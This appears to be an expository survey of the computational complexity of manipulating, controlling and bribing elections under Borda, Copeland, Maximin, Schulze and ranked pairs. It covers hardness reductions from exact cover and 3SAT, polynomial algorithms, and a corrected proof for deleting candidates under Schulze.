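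This hardness offers little protection. Suppose each manipulator in turn ranks p first and then the rivals from the lowest current score to the highest. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that this procedure succeeds whenever the coalition has at least one manipulator more than the minimum, even though the problem is NP-complete.

For Copeland, the result depends on α, the number of points a tie is worth. In *Copeland Voting* (2008), Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved that the problem is NP-complete for two manipulators for every rational α strictly between 0 and 1 except ½. They extended the result to α = 0 and α = 1 in 2010. The case α = ½, the only value for which Copeland satisfies reversal symmetry, appears to be still open.

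### Schulze: a single vote and the destructive test

Schulze's rule has no simple score, but it is easier to manipulate than Maximin. One more vote changes every margin by 1, so it changes the strength of a strongest path by at most 1. Path strengths, like margins, are either all even or all odd, so if p is the sole winner, then S(p, x) ≥ S(x, p) + 2 for every rival x. Removing one vote reduces this lead by at most 2, which leaves p at least level with every rival. A single manipulator can therefore make p the sole winner only if p is already at least tied for the win, as Parkes and Xia point out.

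Conversely, one vote is always enough to turn a joint winner into the sole winner. Schulze's own construction puts p first and imposes two requirements on the rest of the ballot:

- Each candidate stands below their predecessor on some strongest path from p, which strengthens p's paths to everyone by 1.
- Candidate x stands above y whenever S(x, p) > S(y, p), which weakens everyone's paths back to p by 1.

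These requirements never conflict when p is a winner. In the eight-voter cycle, where a and b tie for the win, one vote a > b > c makes a the sole winner. Candidate c needs two votes c > a > b to win alone, because the first only ties c with a and b.

The destructive problem is nearly as simple. M votes can raise S(x, p) by at most M and lower S(p, x) by at most M. To stop p from being the sole winner, the manipulators therefore need some rival x with

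S(x, p) ≥ S(p, x) − 2M.

Parkes and Xia prove that this condition is also sufficient. The ballot in their proof has to strengthen a path from x to p by M and weaken all paths from p to x by M. The weakening uses a group made up of x and every candidate whose strongest path to x is stronger than S(p, x). Every path from p to x enters this group through an arrow with a margin of at most S(p, x), because otherwise the candidate at the arrow's tail would also belong to the group. If all manipulators rank the group above everyone else, they weaken every such arrow by M.

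Some choices of x could make the two aims conflict. To avoid this, Parkes and Xia start with a rival who has the strongest path to p among those who meet the condition. They follow this path to the last candidate who still meets the condition with the same path strength, and replace x with that candidate. One ballot can then achieve both aims, and all M manipulators can cast it.

In the 34-voter election, a leads every rival by 6 to 2. The condition becomes 2 ≥ 6 − 2M, so ending a's sole victory takes at least two voters. Removing a from the winners altogether requires a strict inequality, so it takes at least three.

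### Schulze: coalitions with a favourite

The constructive problem for coalitions is harder, because the manipulators must deal with all rivals at once. Parkes and Xia illustrate this with an election in which p beats r by 10, q beats r by 10, w beats p by 8, r beats w by 6, p beats q by 4, and q and w tie. Two manipulators want p to win alone. They can make p overtake q by both ranking w above r, or make p overtake w by both ranking r above w. They cannot do both, so p cannot win alone, even though they can make p overtake any one rival.

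Parkes and Xia left open how to decide such cases in general. Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues (2013), in *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule*, found a polynomial-time algorithm for any number of manipulators. It first treats the nonunique-winner model. For every rival x it keeps an upper bound U(x) on the strength that x's strongest path to p can have if the manipulation succeeds. The bound starts at S(x, p) + M, and three rules lower it:

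- **Matching.** Candidate p needs a path to x at least as strong as x's path back, so U(x) cannot exceed S(p, x) + M.
- **Route.** If x's path back had strength U(x), p would need an equally strong path to x, and every candidate y on that path could reach p just as strongly by way of x. The path must therefore avoid every y with U(y) < U(x) and every arrow whose margin would stay below U(x) even with M more votes. If no such path exists, U(x) drops by 2.
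- **Spillover.** If the arrow from x to y stays stronger than U(x) even when all manipulators rank y above x, then y's path back cannot be stronger than U(x) either, so U(y) drops to U(x).

The attempt fails if some U(x) falls below S(x, p) − M, because M votes cannot weaken x's path that far. The bounds develop like this in the example with M = 2:

| Step | U(q) | U(r) | U(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
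| Start | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Matching | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Spillover from q to r | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Route: no path from p to w avoids q and r | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lowest value allowed | 4 | 4 | 6 |

No bound falls too low, so two manipulators can make p a joint winner. To build their ballot, the algorithm ranks p first. At each later step, it adds a candidate who has the highest remaining bound and a strong enough arrow from a candidate already on the ballot. This can produce p > r > w > q. If both manipulators cast that ballot, p and q tie at 6 and p is ahead of r and w.

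With one manipulator, U(w) falls to 5, below the minimum of 7, so the attempt fails. Yet q and w each lead p by only 2, and one vote could close either gap separately. The example shows that such gaps are not sufficient for a single manipulator to succeed in the nonunique-winner model, although Menton and Singh took them to be. Gaspers and colleagues make the same point with a five-candidate election. For a single manipulator, aiming for a tie is therefore computationally more intricate than aiming for a sole win, even though a tie is easier to achieve.

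The algorithm also works when p must be the sole winner, because M manipulators can achieve this exactly when M − 1 can make p a joint winner. If M − 1 manipulators can make p a joint winner, one more can make p the sole winner by casting Schulze's tie-resolving vote. Conversely, if M manipulators make p the sole winner, p leads by at least 2, and removing one of their votes reduces that lead by at most 2, so p is still at least a joint winner. In the example, p needs three manipulators to win alone.

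The same computation also has a benign use. Officials who are still collecting ballots can check whether the missing ones could change the result, and stop collecting once the result is settled.

### Why Schulze manipulators can all vote alike

The algorithm looks for a single ballot that every manipulator will cast. Gaspers and colleagues prove that if the manipulators can make a candidate p a winner with different ballots, they can also do so with identical ones. To show this, they compute the strongest paths in the election with the different ballots, then replace every manipulator's ballot with one ranking that meets Schulze's two requirements.

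Such a ranking exists. If x comes just before y on the chosen strongest path from p to y, the arrow from x to y is at least as strong as S(p, y), which is at least S(y, p) because p wins. Candidate x therefore has a path to p through y that is at least as strong as y's strongest path to p, so both requirements allow x to be ranked above y. The new ballots support every arrow on the chosen paths from p, so none of these paths gets weaker. They also oppose at least one arrow that was no stronger than S(x, p) on every path from a rival x to p, so no rival's strongest path to p gets stronger and p still wins.

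The same holds when p has to win alone, because the replacement argument never weakens p's paths or strengthens the paths back, so a strict lead stays strict. Müller and Kosub (2018), in *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting*, reach the same conclusion with an algorithm that constructs a common ballot for the unique-winner model. Menton and Singh disagree, and sketch an election in which the two manipulators must vote differently. In their sketch, p can at best tie with a rival a, and only a third candidate, d, defeats a. But Parkes and Xia prove that a sole Schulze winner has to beat every rival strictly, so p would not win alone.

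Müller and Kosub's algorithm also removes a weakness of the earlier one, which lowers some bounds by only 2 at a time and so takes longer when margins are large. The slowdown matters for weighted votes, but not when every voter counts once, because then no margin exceeds the number of ballots. Their algorithm lowers each bound in a single jump and needs at most about m⁵ steps, whatever the margins.

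### Ranked pairs: hard for a single voter

Under ranked pairs, as under Schulze, manipulators can all cast the same ballot. If their votes make p win, p still wins when every manipulator instead submits the final ranking as a ballot. This change can only strengthen the victories that the rule locked in and weaken those it skipped, so the rule locks in and skips the same ones as before. It is therefore enough to search for one ballot, but Xia and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable one exists is NP-complete even for a single manipulator.

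The proof is a reduction from 3SAT, and a workshop version by Xia, Conitzer and colleagues contains the details. In the constructed election, each clause has a candidate Q′ who beats p, the candidate the coalition wants to elect, by 20 votes. p beats everybody else. For p to win, ranked pairs must not lock in any of these defeats, so for each clause it must first lock in a chain of victories from p to Q′.

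Each of the three terms in a clause corresponds to one possible chain. Candidates x and ¬x stand for a variable and its negation, and Q is a second candidate for the clause. The helper candidates h₁ and h₂ are specific to this term of this clause.

- If the term is x, the chain is p → Q → h₁ → x → ¬x → h₂ → Q′.
- If the term is ¬x, the chain is p → Q → h₂ → h₁ → Q′.

Every victory in these chains has a margin of 30, except that x beats ¬x by 20 in the first and h₂ beats h₁ by 20 in the second. In the second case, h₁ also beats x by 30 and ¬x beats h₂ by 30. Locking in both x over ¬x and h₂ over h₁ would then complete a cycle, so the rule can lock in only one of them.

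The manipulator ranks p first, which lowers every Q′'s victory over p to 19. To make a variable true, the manipulator ranks x above ¬x, which raises that link to 21. To make it false, the manipulator ranks ¬x above x and each h₂ above the matching h₁, which lowers the link from x to ¬x to 19 and raises the links from h₂ to h₁ to 21. If a clause has a true term, it has a complete chain by the time the rule gets down to 19, and its Q′ cannot finish above p. If all three terms are false, no chain is complete by then, and p loses under a tie order that considers Q′ over p first. The manipulator can make p the sole winner exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Parkes and Xia note that the proof works both for a fixed tie order and for the version that considers every tie order.

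Larger margins extend the result to any fixed number of manipulators. Xia and colleagues also show that the number of manipulators needed is hard to approximate. If N is the size of the existing profile, then for any constant ε > 0 it is NP-hard to distinguish elections in which one manipulator suffices from elections that need more than N^(1−ε). The proof relies on the fact that manipulators can all cast the same vote, and uses this to construct elections in which a large coalition can achieve no more than one voter can. The problem is also NP-complete for Borda, but there a fast method comes within one manipulator of the minimum.

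Preventing a victory, called destructive manipulation, is just as hard. It is NP-complete for any fixed number of manipulators and any fixed tie order. Parkes and Xia prove this by adding a candidate z to the construction. Candidate z beats everyone except p by margins so large that the rule locks in these victories first, and it beats p by a margin small enough for the manipulators to overturn. If the rule then locks in any Q′ over p, z ranks above p through Q′ and wins. Candidate z loses only if p blocks every Q′, which again requires a satisfying assignment.

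Few well-known rules are this hard for a lone voter to manipulate. The others include the single transferable vote, Copeland with the chess tie-break from 1989, and the rules of Nanson and Baldwin, which eliminate candidates by their Borda scores. In large elections, deciding whether a coalition can change the winner is usually much easier than these worst-case results suggest.

### The five rules compared

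The entries for Schulze and ranked pairs agree with the overview by Maushagen and colleagues, who list them for both winner models.

| Rule | Make p win, one manipulator | Make p win, two or more manipulators | Stop p from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | P | NP-complete | P |
| Copeland | P | NP-complete for rational α ≠ ½, apparently open for α = ½ | P |
| Maximin | P | NP-complete | P |
| Schulze | P | P | P |
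| Ranked pairs, fixed tie order | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

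## Deciding whether adding, removing or bribing voters can change the winner

Manipulators can cast any ballots they like, but a chair who adds or removes voters can't change how those voters vote. A ballot that helps p against one rival may hurt p against another, so a chair who wants p to win needs a set of ballots whose combined effect makes p win. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete under all five rules. If the chair only wants p to lose, the problem is easy for Borda but NP-complete for the other four.

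### Exact covers and the voters to admit

Most of the proofs start from exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-complete problem. Given q elements, where q is a multiple of 3, and a list of triples of these elements, can we choose q/3 triples that together contain every element exactly once? With nine elements, this means finding three triples that do not overlap.

Parkes and Xia turn the elements into candidates a₁ to a₉ and add two more candidates, c and d. The registered voters produce these margins:

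- c over d: 8
- d over each element: 18
- each element over c: 10
- any two elements tie

McGarvey's construction needs 260 ballots for this. There is one unregistered voter for each triple, who ranks the triple's three elements first, then c, then d, then the other six elements. The chair may add up to three of these voters and wants c to be the only winner.

Under Schulze's rule, every useful path from c starts with the arrow to d, because c loses to all the elements. The strength of c's paths is therefore c's margin over d, and for c to win, every element's margin over c must fall below that number. Each new voter raises c's margin over d by 1, raises the margins over c of the three elements in the voter's triple by 1, and lowers those of the other six by 1.

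| Margin | Before | After three voters, element in one triple | After three voters, element in two triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| c over d | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Element over c | 10 | 9 | 11 |

If the three triples form an exact cover, c beats everyone by 11 to 9. If they overlap, some element appears at least twice, and c at best ties with that element. Fewer than three voters are not enough either. With two, for example, c's margin over d is 10, and any element in a chosen triple still beats c by at least 10. So c can be the sole winner if and only if an exact cover exists.

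The same election works for ranked pairs. The rule first locks in d's victories over the elements, which still have the largest margins. After an exact cover, it locks in c's victory over d, with margin 11, then skips the elements' victories over c, with margin 9, because each would close a cycle, so c wins. If an element appears in two triples, its victory over c has the same margin as c's victory over d. Parkes and Xia use a tie order that places c over d last, so the rule locks in the element's victory, skips c over d and elects d. They note that the proof can be adapted to other tie orders.

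Since ranked pairs elects either c or d here, stopping d is as hard as electing c. Under Schulze's rule, overlapping triples can tie c and d at 11, so d can lose its sole victory without an exact cover. Parkes and Xia therefore lower the initial margin of c over d from 8 to 6. An exact cover then ties c and d at 9, while any overlap leaves d ahead by at least 11 to 9. Together, the two versions cover both winner models. With an initial margin of 8, an exact cover is necessary to make c the only winner or to remove d from the winners. With 6, it is necessary to make c a joint winner or to end d's sole victory.

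When the chair deletes voters, the margins describe the whole electorate, which includes one voter per triple with the ballot d > the other six elements > c > the triple. Removing this voter changes c's margins in the same way as admitting the earlier voter did. The chair might want to remove other voters instead, so Parkes and Xia place c around the middle or higher on all remaining ballots. Any of these ballots with d above c has at most five elements above c, so removing it weakens at most five elements against c instead of six. Three removals can then bring all nine margins down to 9 only if all three removed voters are triple voters.

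### Maximin and Copeland

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, prove that adding and deleting voters are NP-complete for Maximin in both the constructive and the destructive form. Their election for adding voters needs only twelve registered voters when there are nine elements:

- six rank d > the elements > p
- three rank p > the elements > d
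- three rank p > d > the elements

With Maximin scores again counted in voters rather than margins, p and d both start with 6. The pool again has one voter per triple, who ranks the other six elements first, then p, then the triple, then d. Since all these voters put d last, d stays at 6. For p to reach 7, each of the nine elements needs at least one new voter who ranks p above it. With three new voters, this requires their triples to form an exact cover. p then wins alone, because no element can exceed 6.

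For the destructive problem, we leave out one of the voters who rank p > the elements > d. Candidate p then starts one point behind d and can tie with d only with an exact cover.

Copeland counts victories, so the chair has to reverse several contests at once. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) show in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* that both forms of adding and deleting voters are NP-complete for every rational α from 0 to 1. Suppose there are twelve elements, the chair may add four voters from a pool, and the leader r is twelve points ahead of p. r beats each element by 1, and a candidate s beats p by 3. All other margins are too large to reverse. Each voter in the pool ranks p first, s last, and r below every element outside the voter's triple but above those in it.

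If four triples form an exact cover, each element is ranked above r on three of the new ballots and below r on one. This turns r's one-vote wins over all twelve elements into one-vote losses, so p overtakes s and wins by one point. An element that appears in two triples gains no net votes on r, so r still beats it and p cannot win alone.

### Why Borda is different when the aim is to stop p

Under Borda, p's total lead over a rival x is the sum of its leads on the individual ballots, some of which may be negative. To bring x past p, the chair removes the k ballots that favour p over x the most, or adds the k pool ballots that favour x over p the most. Each ballot changes the lead by the same amount whichever others are chosen. The chair repeats this for each rival and succeeds if any of them passes p. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (Zhou, Wang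 and Guo, 2024) accordingly lists destructive control by adding or deleting votes as solvable in polynomial time.

Under the other four rules, a rival's standing against p also depends on contests with third candidates. In the Schulze election above, d can reach c through any of nine elements. The chair must weaken all nine routes, but each available ballot strengthens three of them. How much a ballot helps therefore depends on which other ballots the chair picks.

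Manipulators avoid this difficulty under Copeland and Maximin by ranking x first and p last, but a chair may have no such ballot to add or remove.

Making p win is also hard under Borda, because p has to overtake all rivals at once. Suppose eighteen registered voters rank nine elements first, then p, then 100 filler candidates. Each element takes each of the first nine places twice, so it leads p by 90 points. A pool voter ranks p first, then six elements, then the fillers, and the remaining triple of elements last. With this ballot, p gains more than 100 points on each element of the triple but at most 6 on any other element. After three such ballots, an element in none of the triples still leads p by at least 72 points, so p wins only if the three triples contain all nine elements.

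### Choosing whom to bribe

A briber can rewrite ballots however they like but must choose which ones to rewrite, and this choice can require solving the same puzzle. In the proof for Copeland by Faliszewski and colleagues, the briber can change three votes, and the candidates are p, u, v and nine elements. Candidates u and v each beat p by 5, every element beats p by 1, and u beats everyone except p by at least 7.

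Each changed ballot moves a margin by at most 2, so three can move it by at most 6. Therefore only p can overtake u, and only by beating everyone. To reverse p's defeats by u and v, the briber must choose three voters who all rank both u and v above p. To reverse the nine narrow defeats as well, each element must be above p on at least one of these three ballots. Each voter who ranks u and v above p ranks at most one triple of elements above p, so the three triples must form an exact cover. The number of voters is odd, so there are no ties and the proof works for every α. A similar election proves the result for the other winner model, and *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* adapts the method to Maximin.

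For Schulze, Parkes and Xia reuse their election for deleting voters but raise each element's margin over c from 10 to 16. If the briber moves c to the top of a triple voter's ballot, c gains 2 against d and against each of the six elements outside the triple, but nothing against the elements in it. If the bribed voters' triples form an exact cover, c beats d by 14 and each element beats c by 12. If an element is in two of those triples, it still beats c by 14, so c cannot be the only winner. For the destructive version, c's margin over d starts at 6, and d also needs larger margins over the elements, for example 30, so that bribed voters cannot lift an element past d.

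These hardness proofs require a budget that grows with the election. Parkes and Xia point out that destructive bribery is easy for Schulze if the budget k is a constant. We try every set of k voters, remove their ballots, and check whether k manipulators in their place could stop p from winning. The same approach works for a briber who wants p to win, because Gaspers and colleagues give a polynomial algorithm for constructive manipulation. It also works for destructive bribery under Copeland and Maximin, since destructive manipulation is easy there for coalitions of any size. With n voters, the number of sets still grows like nᵏ, and is about 170 billion for 10,000 voters and a budget of three.

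Ranked pairs does not become easy in this way, because removing one ballot leaves the problem of a single manipulator, which is NP-complete. Parkes and Xia cite Xia's proof that, under some fixed tie-breaking orders, both forms of bribery are NP-hard even if the briber may change only one vote.

Under Borda, destructive bribery is as easy as destructive voter control. For each rival x, the briber rewrites the k ballots that favour p over x the most, putting x first and p last. Constructive bribery is NP-complete. The proof adds filler candidates to the election and has some voters rank a triple first, then the fillers, then p. Rewriting one of these ballots gains p an extra hundred points or so over each member of that triple, so the briber again has to find triples that together contain every element.

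Bribery can become computationally easier when bribes are priced differently. In microbribery, which Faliszewski and colleagues study for Copeland, voters may have cyclic preferences, and the briber pays separately for each pair of candidates whose order a voter reverses, so each payment affects only one contest. Destructive microbribery is in P for every α. Constructive microbribery is in P for α = 0 and α = 1, where the algorithm represents points as flow in a minimum-cost flow problem.

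### What this means for the margin of victory

Auditors face the destructive bribery problem when they want to know how many wrongly recorded ballots could have changed the result. In the 34-voter election, a wins under Schulze, Maximin and Borda. If one ballot recorded as a > d > b > c should have read b > d > a > c, correcting it makes b the winner under Borda and leaves a tied with b under Schulze and Maximin. Ending a's sole victory under Schulze or Maximin took two additional voters but takes only one changed ballot, because a changed ballot can move a margin by 2 and an additional one only by 1.

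Because destructive bribery is hard for Schulze, ranked pairs, Maximin and Copeland, no polynomial-time algorithm computes the exact margin of victory under these rules unless P = NP. For Borda, going through the rivals one at a time finds the margin quickly.

Auditors can still compute a lower bound on the number of ballots that must change to alter a Schulze result. Changing one ballot weakens the winner's strongest path to a rival by at most 2 and strengthens the path back by at most 2. If the winner's smallest lead over any rival is L, at least L/4 ballots must therefore change before the winner stops being the sole winner. In the destructive bribery election above, d leads c by 16 to 6, so at least three ballots must change. Deciding whether three are enough is the covering puzzle. An audit that relies on the lower bound won't be too lenient, but it may check more ballots than necessary.

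### Replacing voters and using exact numbers

A chair who replaces voters must add a new voter for each one removed. In related problems, the chair must add and delete exact numbers of voters, even if fewer changes would be enough. This can block an attack, because the last required change may undo the effect of the earlier ones.

When the chair has separate upper limits for adding, deleting and bribing voters, the combined problem is at least as hard as each of its parts, because setting all limits but one to zero leaves an ordinary attack. This argument fails when the numbers of changes must be exact or must match. Maushagen and colleagues therefore proved separately in 2024 that replacing voters, and adding and deleting exact numbers of voters, are NP-complete for Schulze and ranked pairs. These results hold for the constructive and destructive forms and in both winner models.

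Their election has nine elements and two further candidates, w and p. The margins can be set as follows:

- p over w: 100
- each element over p: 110
- w over each element: far more than 110

At first w is the only Schulze winner. Three of the registered voters rank w first, then the elements, then p. Each pool voter ranks a triple first, then p, then the other six elements, then w. The chair must replace three voters.

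Removing the three registered voters raises p's margin over w to 103 and lowers each element's margin over p to 107. Adding three pool voters then raises p's margin over w to 106. If their triples form an exact cover, each element's margin over p also falls to 106, so p ties with w. If an element is in two of the triples, its margin over p rises to 108 and w stays ahead. Lowering the elements' initial margin over p to 108 handles the other winner model, because an exact cover then puts p ahead of w by 106 to 104. For ranked pairs, Maushagen and colleagues also give the elements large margins over one another in a fixed order to prevent cycles among them.

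Replacing voters is also NP-complete for Maximin and Copeland, in both forms. To prove this for Maximin, it is enough to take the election with twelve voters and increase the group that ranks d > the elements > p from six voters to ten. Candidate d then starts with 10 points and p with 6. Removing three voters from this group lowers d to 7, and p reaches 7 only if the three new voters' triples contain every element.

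For Borda, the election with 100 fillers also works for replacing voters. Removing three registered voters reduces an element's lead over p by at most 27, so an element outside all three chosen triples still leads by at least 45. Stopping p remains easy, because the chair can take each rival in turn and replace the registered ballots that hurt it most with the pool ballots that help it most.

### The five rules compared

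The first two columns of results apply to adding, deleting, replacing and bribing voters, with no fixed limit on the budget. Splitting the voters into two first-round groups is a separate problem.

| Rule | Make p win | Stop p from winning | Stop p by bribing a constant number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | NP-complete | P | P |
| Copeland, any rational α | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
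| Maximin | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Schulze | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Ranked pairs, fixed tie order | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete even for one voter under some tie orders |

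## Deciding whether adding or removing candidates can change the winner

In the 34-voter election, a wins under Schulze, Maximin and Borda even though b beats a by 2, because b loses to d by 6. Deleting d, who came last under Borda, makes b the winner under all three rules. Schulze and Maximin elect b because b beats both remaining rivals, a by 2 and c by 8, and is therefore the Condorcet winner. Under Borda, b gets 39 points, a 35 and c 28. Ranked pairs already elected b, but deleting c instead of d makes a the winner, because the rule then locks in a over d and d over b, and skips b over a.

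In the same example, if only a, b and c are registered, a chair can stop b from winning by adding d. New candidates do not change the existing margins, but they add opponents and new paths in the weighted majority graph. Under the four Condorcet-consistent rules, a candidate who beats every registered and potential rival head to head still wins whichever rivals are added or removed, but this is not necessarily true under Borda. For all other candidates, the chair has to work out which candidates to add or remove. The chair can try every set when there are few candidates, but the number of sets doubles with each additional candidate.

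### Adding candidates under Schulze and ranked pairs

Parkes and Xia prove that control by adding candidates is hard for both rules, again by a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets. In an instance with nine elements, the registered candidates are c, whom the chair wants to elect, and a₁ to a₉, one for each element. There is one potential newcomer for each triple, and the chair may admit three of them. Each element's candidate beats c by 4, c beats every newcomer by 6, and each newcomer beats the candidates for the three elements of its triple by 6. All other pairs tie.

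Each added candidate creates a path of strength 6 from c to three elements, whose paths back to c have strength only 4. An element outside all the chosen triples still beats c, because c's best path to it has strength 0. Under Schulze's rule, c therefore wins exactly when the three triples contain all nine elements and so form an exact cover. Ranked pairs gives the same result because it locks in the victories by 6 first, then skips an element's victory over c if c already ranks above that element.

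For ranked pairs, adding a candidate d turns this into a proof for destructive control. Candidate d loses to c by 2 and beats everyone else by 6. If the chair finds an exact cover, the rule skips all the elements' victories over c and later locks in c's victory over d, so d loses. Otherwise, some element stays above c. Since d is above that element, the rule skips c's victory over d and elects d.

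This extension does not work for Schulze's rule because d always has a path of strength 4 to c through an element, while the strongest path from c to d has strength only 2. An exact cover gives c strong paths to the elements, but it doesn't remove the elements' victories over c.

### Adding without a limit

If the chair may add any number of new candidates, the election above is easy to control, because adding all of them covers every element. A hardness proof for unlimited adding therefore needs new candidates that work against the chair's goal when they run together.

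Menton and Singh turn a 3SAT formula into an election where the chair can add two newcomers for each variable, "true" and "false". Candidate p has a path of strength 4 to every newcomer. Each newcomer beats the clauses it satisfies by 4, and the clauses beat p by only 2, so p needs every clause to be satisfied by some newcomer. Each variable also has a registered candidate x, who loses to p by 2. Candidate x beats "false" by 4, "false" beats "true" by 4, and "true" beats p by 4. If the chair adds both newcomers, x has a path of strength 4 to p and p has only a path of strength 2 to x, so p loses. Another registered candidate for each variable forces the chair to add at least one of the two, so the chair must choose one truth value for every variable.

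For ranked pairs, we can keep the exact cover election, raise its margins of 6 to 8, and penalise overlaps. For each pair of overlapping triples we register two candidates y and z, with these margins:

- c beats y by 8, y beats z by 6, and z beats c by 4
- z beats one of the two newcomers by 8, that newcomer beats the other by 8, and the other beats y by 8

If both newcomers run, the rule locks in a chain from z to y before it considers y over z, so it skips y over z and locks in z over c. If at most one of them runs, c ranks above z through y. So c wins only if the chosen triples cover all the elements without overlapping. Adding d as before, with victories by 8, gives the destructive version.

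### The corrected proof for deleting candidates under Schulze

The proof that deleting candidates is hard under Schulze's rule contained an error for more than ten years. Menton and Singh reduced from 3SAT, with a deletion limit k equal to the number of clauses. The election contains p, a helper a, and one candidate for each literal in each clause. It also contains k + 1 copies of a clause candidate for each clause and of a negation candidate for each pair of contradictory literals, such as x and ¬x, so that the chair cannot delete every copy.

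In their version, all victories have a margin of 2. Each clause candidate beats the clause's first literal, the first literal beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats p. Contradictory literals both beat their negation candidates, who beat p. Candidate p beats a, and a beats every literal.

Deleting a literal candidate represents making that literal true. The chair has to delete one literal from every clause to break that clause's chain to p. Deleting two contradictory literals leaves p without a path to their negation candidates, who then beat p. The chair's choices should therefore match the formula's satisfying assignments.

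Maushagen and colleagues found a formula with two clauses for which this fails:

(x₁ or x₂ or ¬x₃) and (¬x₁ or x₂ or x₃)

Making x₂ true satisfies the formula. But the first clause also has a path to p through x₁ and then a negation candidate, so the chair has to delete x₁. The second clause has a similar path through ¬x₁, so the chair has to delete ¬x₁ as well. This uses up both deletions and leaves p with no path to the negation candidates for x₁ and ¬x₁, so the chair cannot make p a winner even though the formula is satisfiable.

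The repair keeps the candidates and changes the margins:

| Victory | Original | Corrected, p among the winners | Corrected, p the only winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the chain from a clause to p | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| p over a, and a over each literal | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| a over each clause candidate | tie | 2 | 4 |
| Literal over negation candidate | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Negation candidate over p | 2 | 2 | 2 |

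The detours still exist, but they have strength 2, and p now has a return path through a that is at least as strong. Only the chains of literals can still prevent p from winning, so the chair again needs one true literal from each clause. Menton agreed with the correction in an email to Maushagen and colleagues in December 2023. The last column extends the result to the unique-winner model, which the original proof did not cover.

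### Stopping a Schulze winner by deleting candidates

Deleting candidates can only remove paths, so to stop p from winning, the chair needs a rival x who already has a path to p. The chair must then cut every path from p to x that is at least as strong as x's path to p. Consider the graph that keeps only the arrows with a margin of at least w. The chair succeeds if, for some x and w, x can still reach p in this graph after the deletions but p can no longer reach x.

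Menton and Singh call this problem path-preserving vertex cut. Given a directed graph, two nodes s and t and a number k, the task is to decide whether deleting at most k other nodes can remove every path from s to t while leaving at least one path from t to s. Without the last condition, this is the ordinary vertex cut problem, which network flow methods solve in polynomial time. The extra condition matters because the smallest cut may also remove every path from t to s.

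Menton and Singh placed the deletion problem in P in an early preprint, but they withdrew the claim and listed the problem as open in 2013. In 2024 Maushagen and colleagues presented a polynomial-time algorithm for the nonunique-winner model.

The algorithm relies on the claim that the chair only needs to consider deleting candidates who directly beat the rival. Suppose a smallest set of deletions lets a rival x overtake p. If the deletions remove every strong path from p to another candidate y, and y still has a strong path to x, then y can reach p through x and so overtakes p too. We can therefore replace x with y, choosing a y closer to the deleted candidates each time, until the deleted candidates all directly beat the rival. For each rival, the algorithm takes the strong paths from p to that rival and deletes every candidate who comes immediately before the rival on such a path, if the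 budget allows it.

Maushagen and colleagues note that the method fails in the unique-winner model, where a rival only has to tie with p. They give an election in which deleting two candidates lets a third tie with p, although neither of the deleted candidates beats the third directly.

The method also fails in the nonunique-winner model. Suppose p beats d by 4, d beats x, y and z by 4, and x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, all by 4. Suppose also that x beats p by 2 and all other pairs tie. Deleting d stops p, because x then has a path of strength 2 to p, while p has only a path of strength 0 to x. The algorithm misses this with a budget of one because the last candidate before x on the strong paths from p is either d or z, so it would have to delete both. The same problem arises for the paths from p to y and to z.

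The gap is the assumption that all the deleted candidates end up in front of one rival. In general, they may be in front of several candidates who can all reach one another. Protecting any one of these candidates separately then requires more deletions than the original cut.

No polynomial-time algorithm can close this gap unless P = NP, because the deletion problem is NP-complete. We can show this by a reduction from set cover, which asks whether at most K of some given sets together contain every item. The election has these margins, and all other pairs tie:

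- For each item and each set that contains it, there is a stepping stone, whom p beats by 4.
- Candidate t beats the stepping stones of the first item, who beat those of the second item, and so on. The stepping stones of the last item beat q. All these margins are 4, but q beats p by only 2.
- A set with r items has r + 1 guards. The set's stepping stones beat its guards by 4, and every guard beats t by 4.
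- One group of spare candidates loses to p and beats q, and another group loses to t and beats every guard, all by 4. Each group is larger than the chair's budget.

Candidate p always has a path of strength 4 to the stepping stones, to q and to the first group of spares, so none of them can overtake p. The others can reach p only through t, and if p reaches t, it reaches all of them. The chair must therefore stop p from reaching t while keeping a chain from t to p with one stepping stone for each item.

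For each set, this means deleting either all r stepping stones or all r + 1 guards. The sets that keep their stepping stones must together contain every item, and each of them requires one more deletion than a set whose stepping stones are deleted. If the number of deletions allowed is the total size of all the sets plus K, the chair can stop p from winning exactly when K sets can cover the items. If p also beats t, the guards and the second group of spares by 2, t can at best tie with p, and the same argument works for the unique-winner model.

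This reduction does not come from a published paper, so readers should check the steps before relying on it. It also shows that path-preserving vertex cut is NP-complete, since a fast algorithm for that problem would solve the deletion problem. *Directed Reachability-Preserving Minimum Edge Cut* (2026) proves a similar result for a related problem, in which the goal is to delete arrows so that one destination becomes unreachable while another stays reachable.

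### Stopping a Schulze winner by adding candidates

Maushagen and colleagues list destructive control by adding candidates as open in both winner models. More recent work on Schulze's rule addresses other questions. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of control always succeed on the same elections. *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting* (Cechlárová, Rothe and colleagues, 2026) studies parties that each choose one nominee.

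The adding problem is nevertheless solvable in polynomial time, by another argument that does not come from a published paper. For each possible rival x, registered or not, and each margin w, we keep only the arrows with a margin of at least w and proceed as follows:

1. Mark x and every registered candidate who can reach x through registered candidates. If this marks p, move on to the next choice of x and w.
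2. Rule out every newcomer who beats a marked candidate.
3. Find the path from x to p that uses the fewest of the remaining newcomers, counting x if x is a newcomer too.

If the path contains no more new candidates than the chair is allowed to add, the chair adds them. None of them leads to a marked candidate, so p still cannot reach x, and x now beats p.

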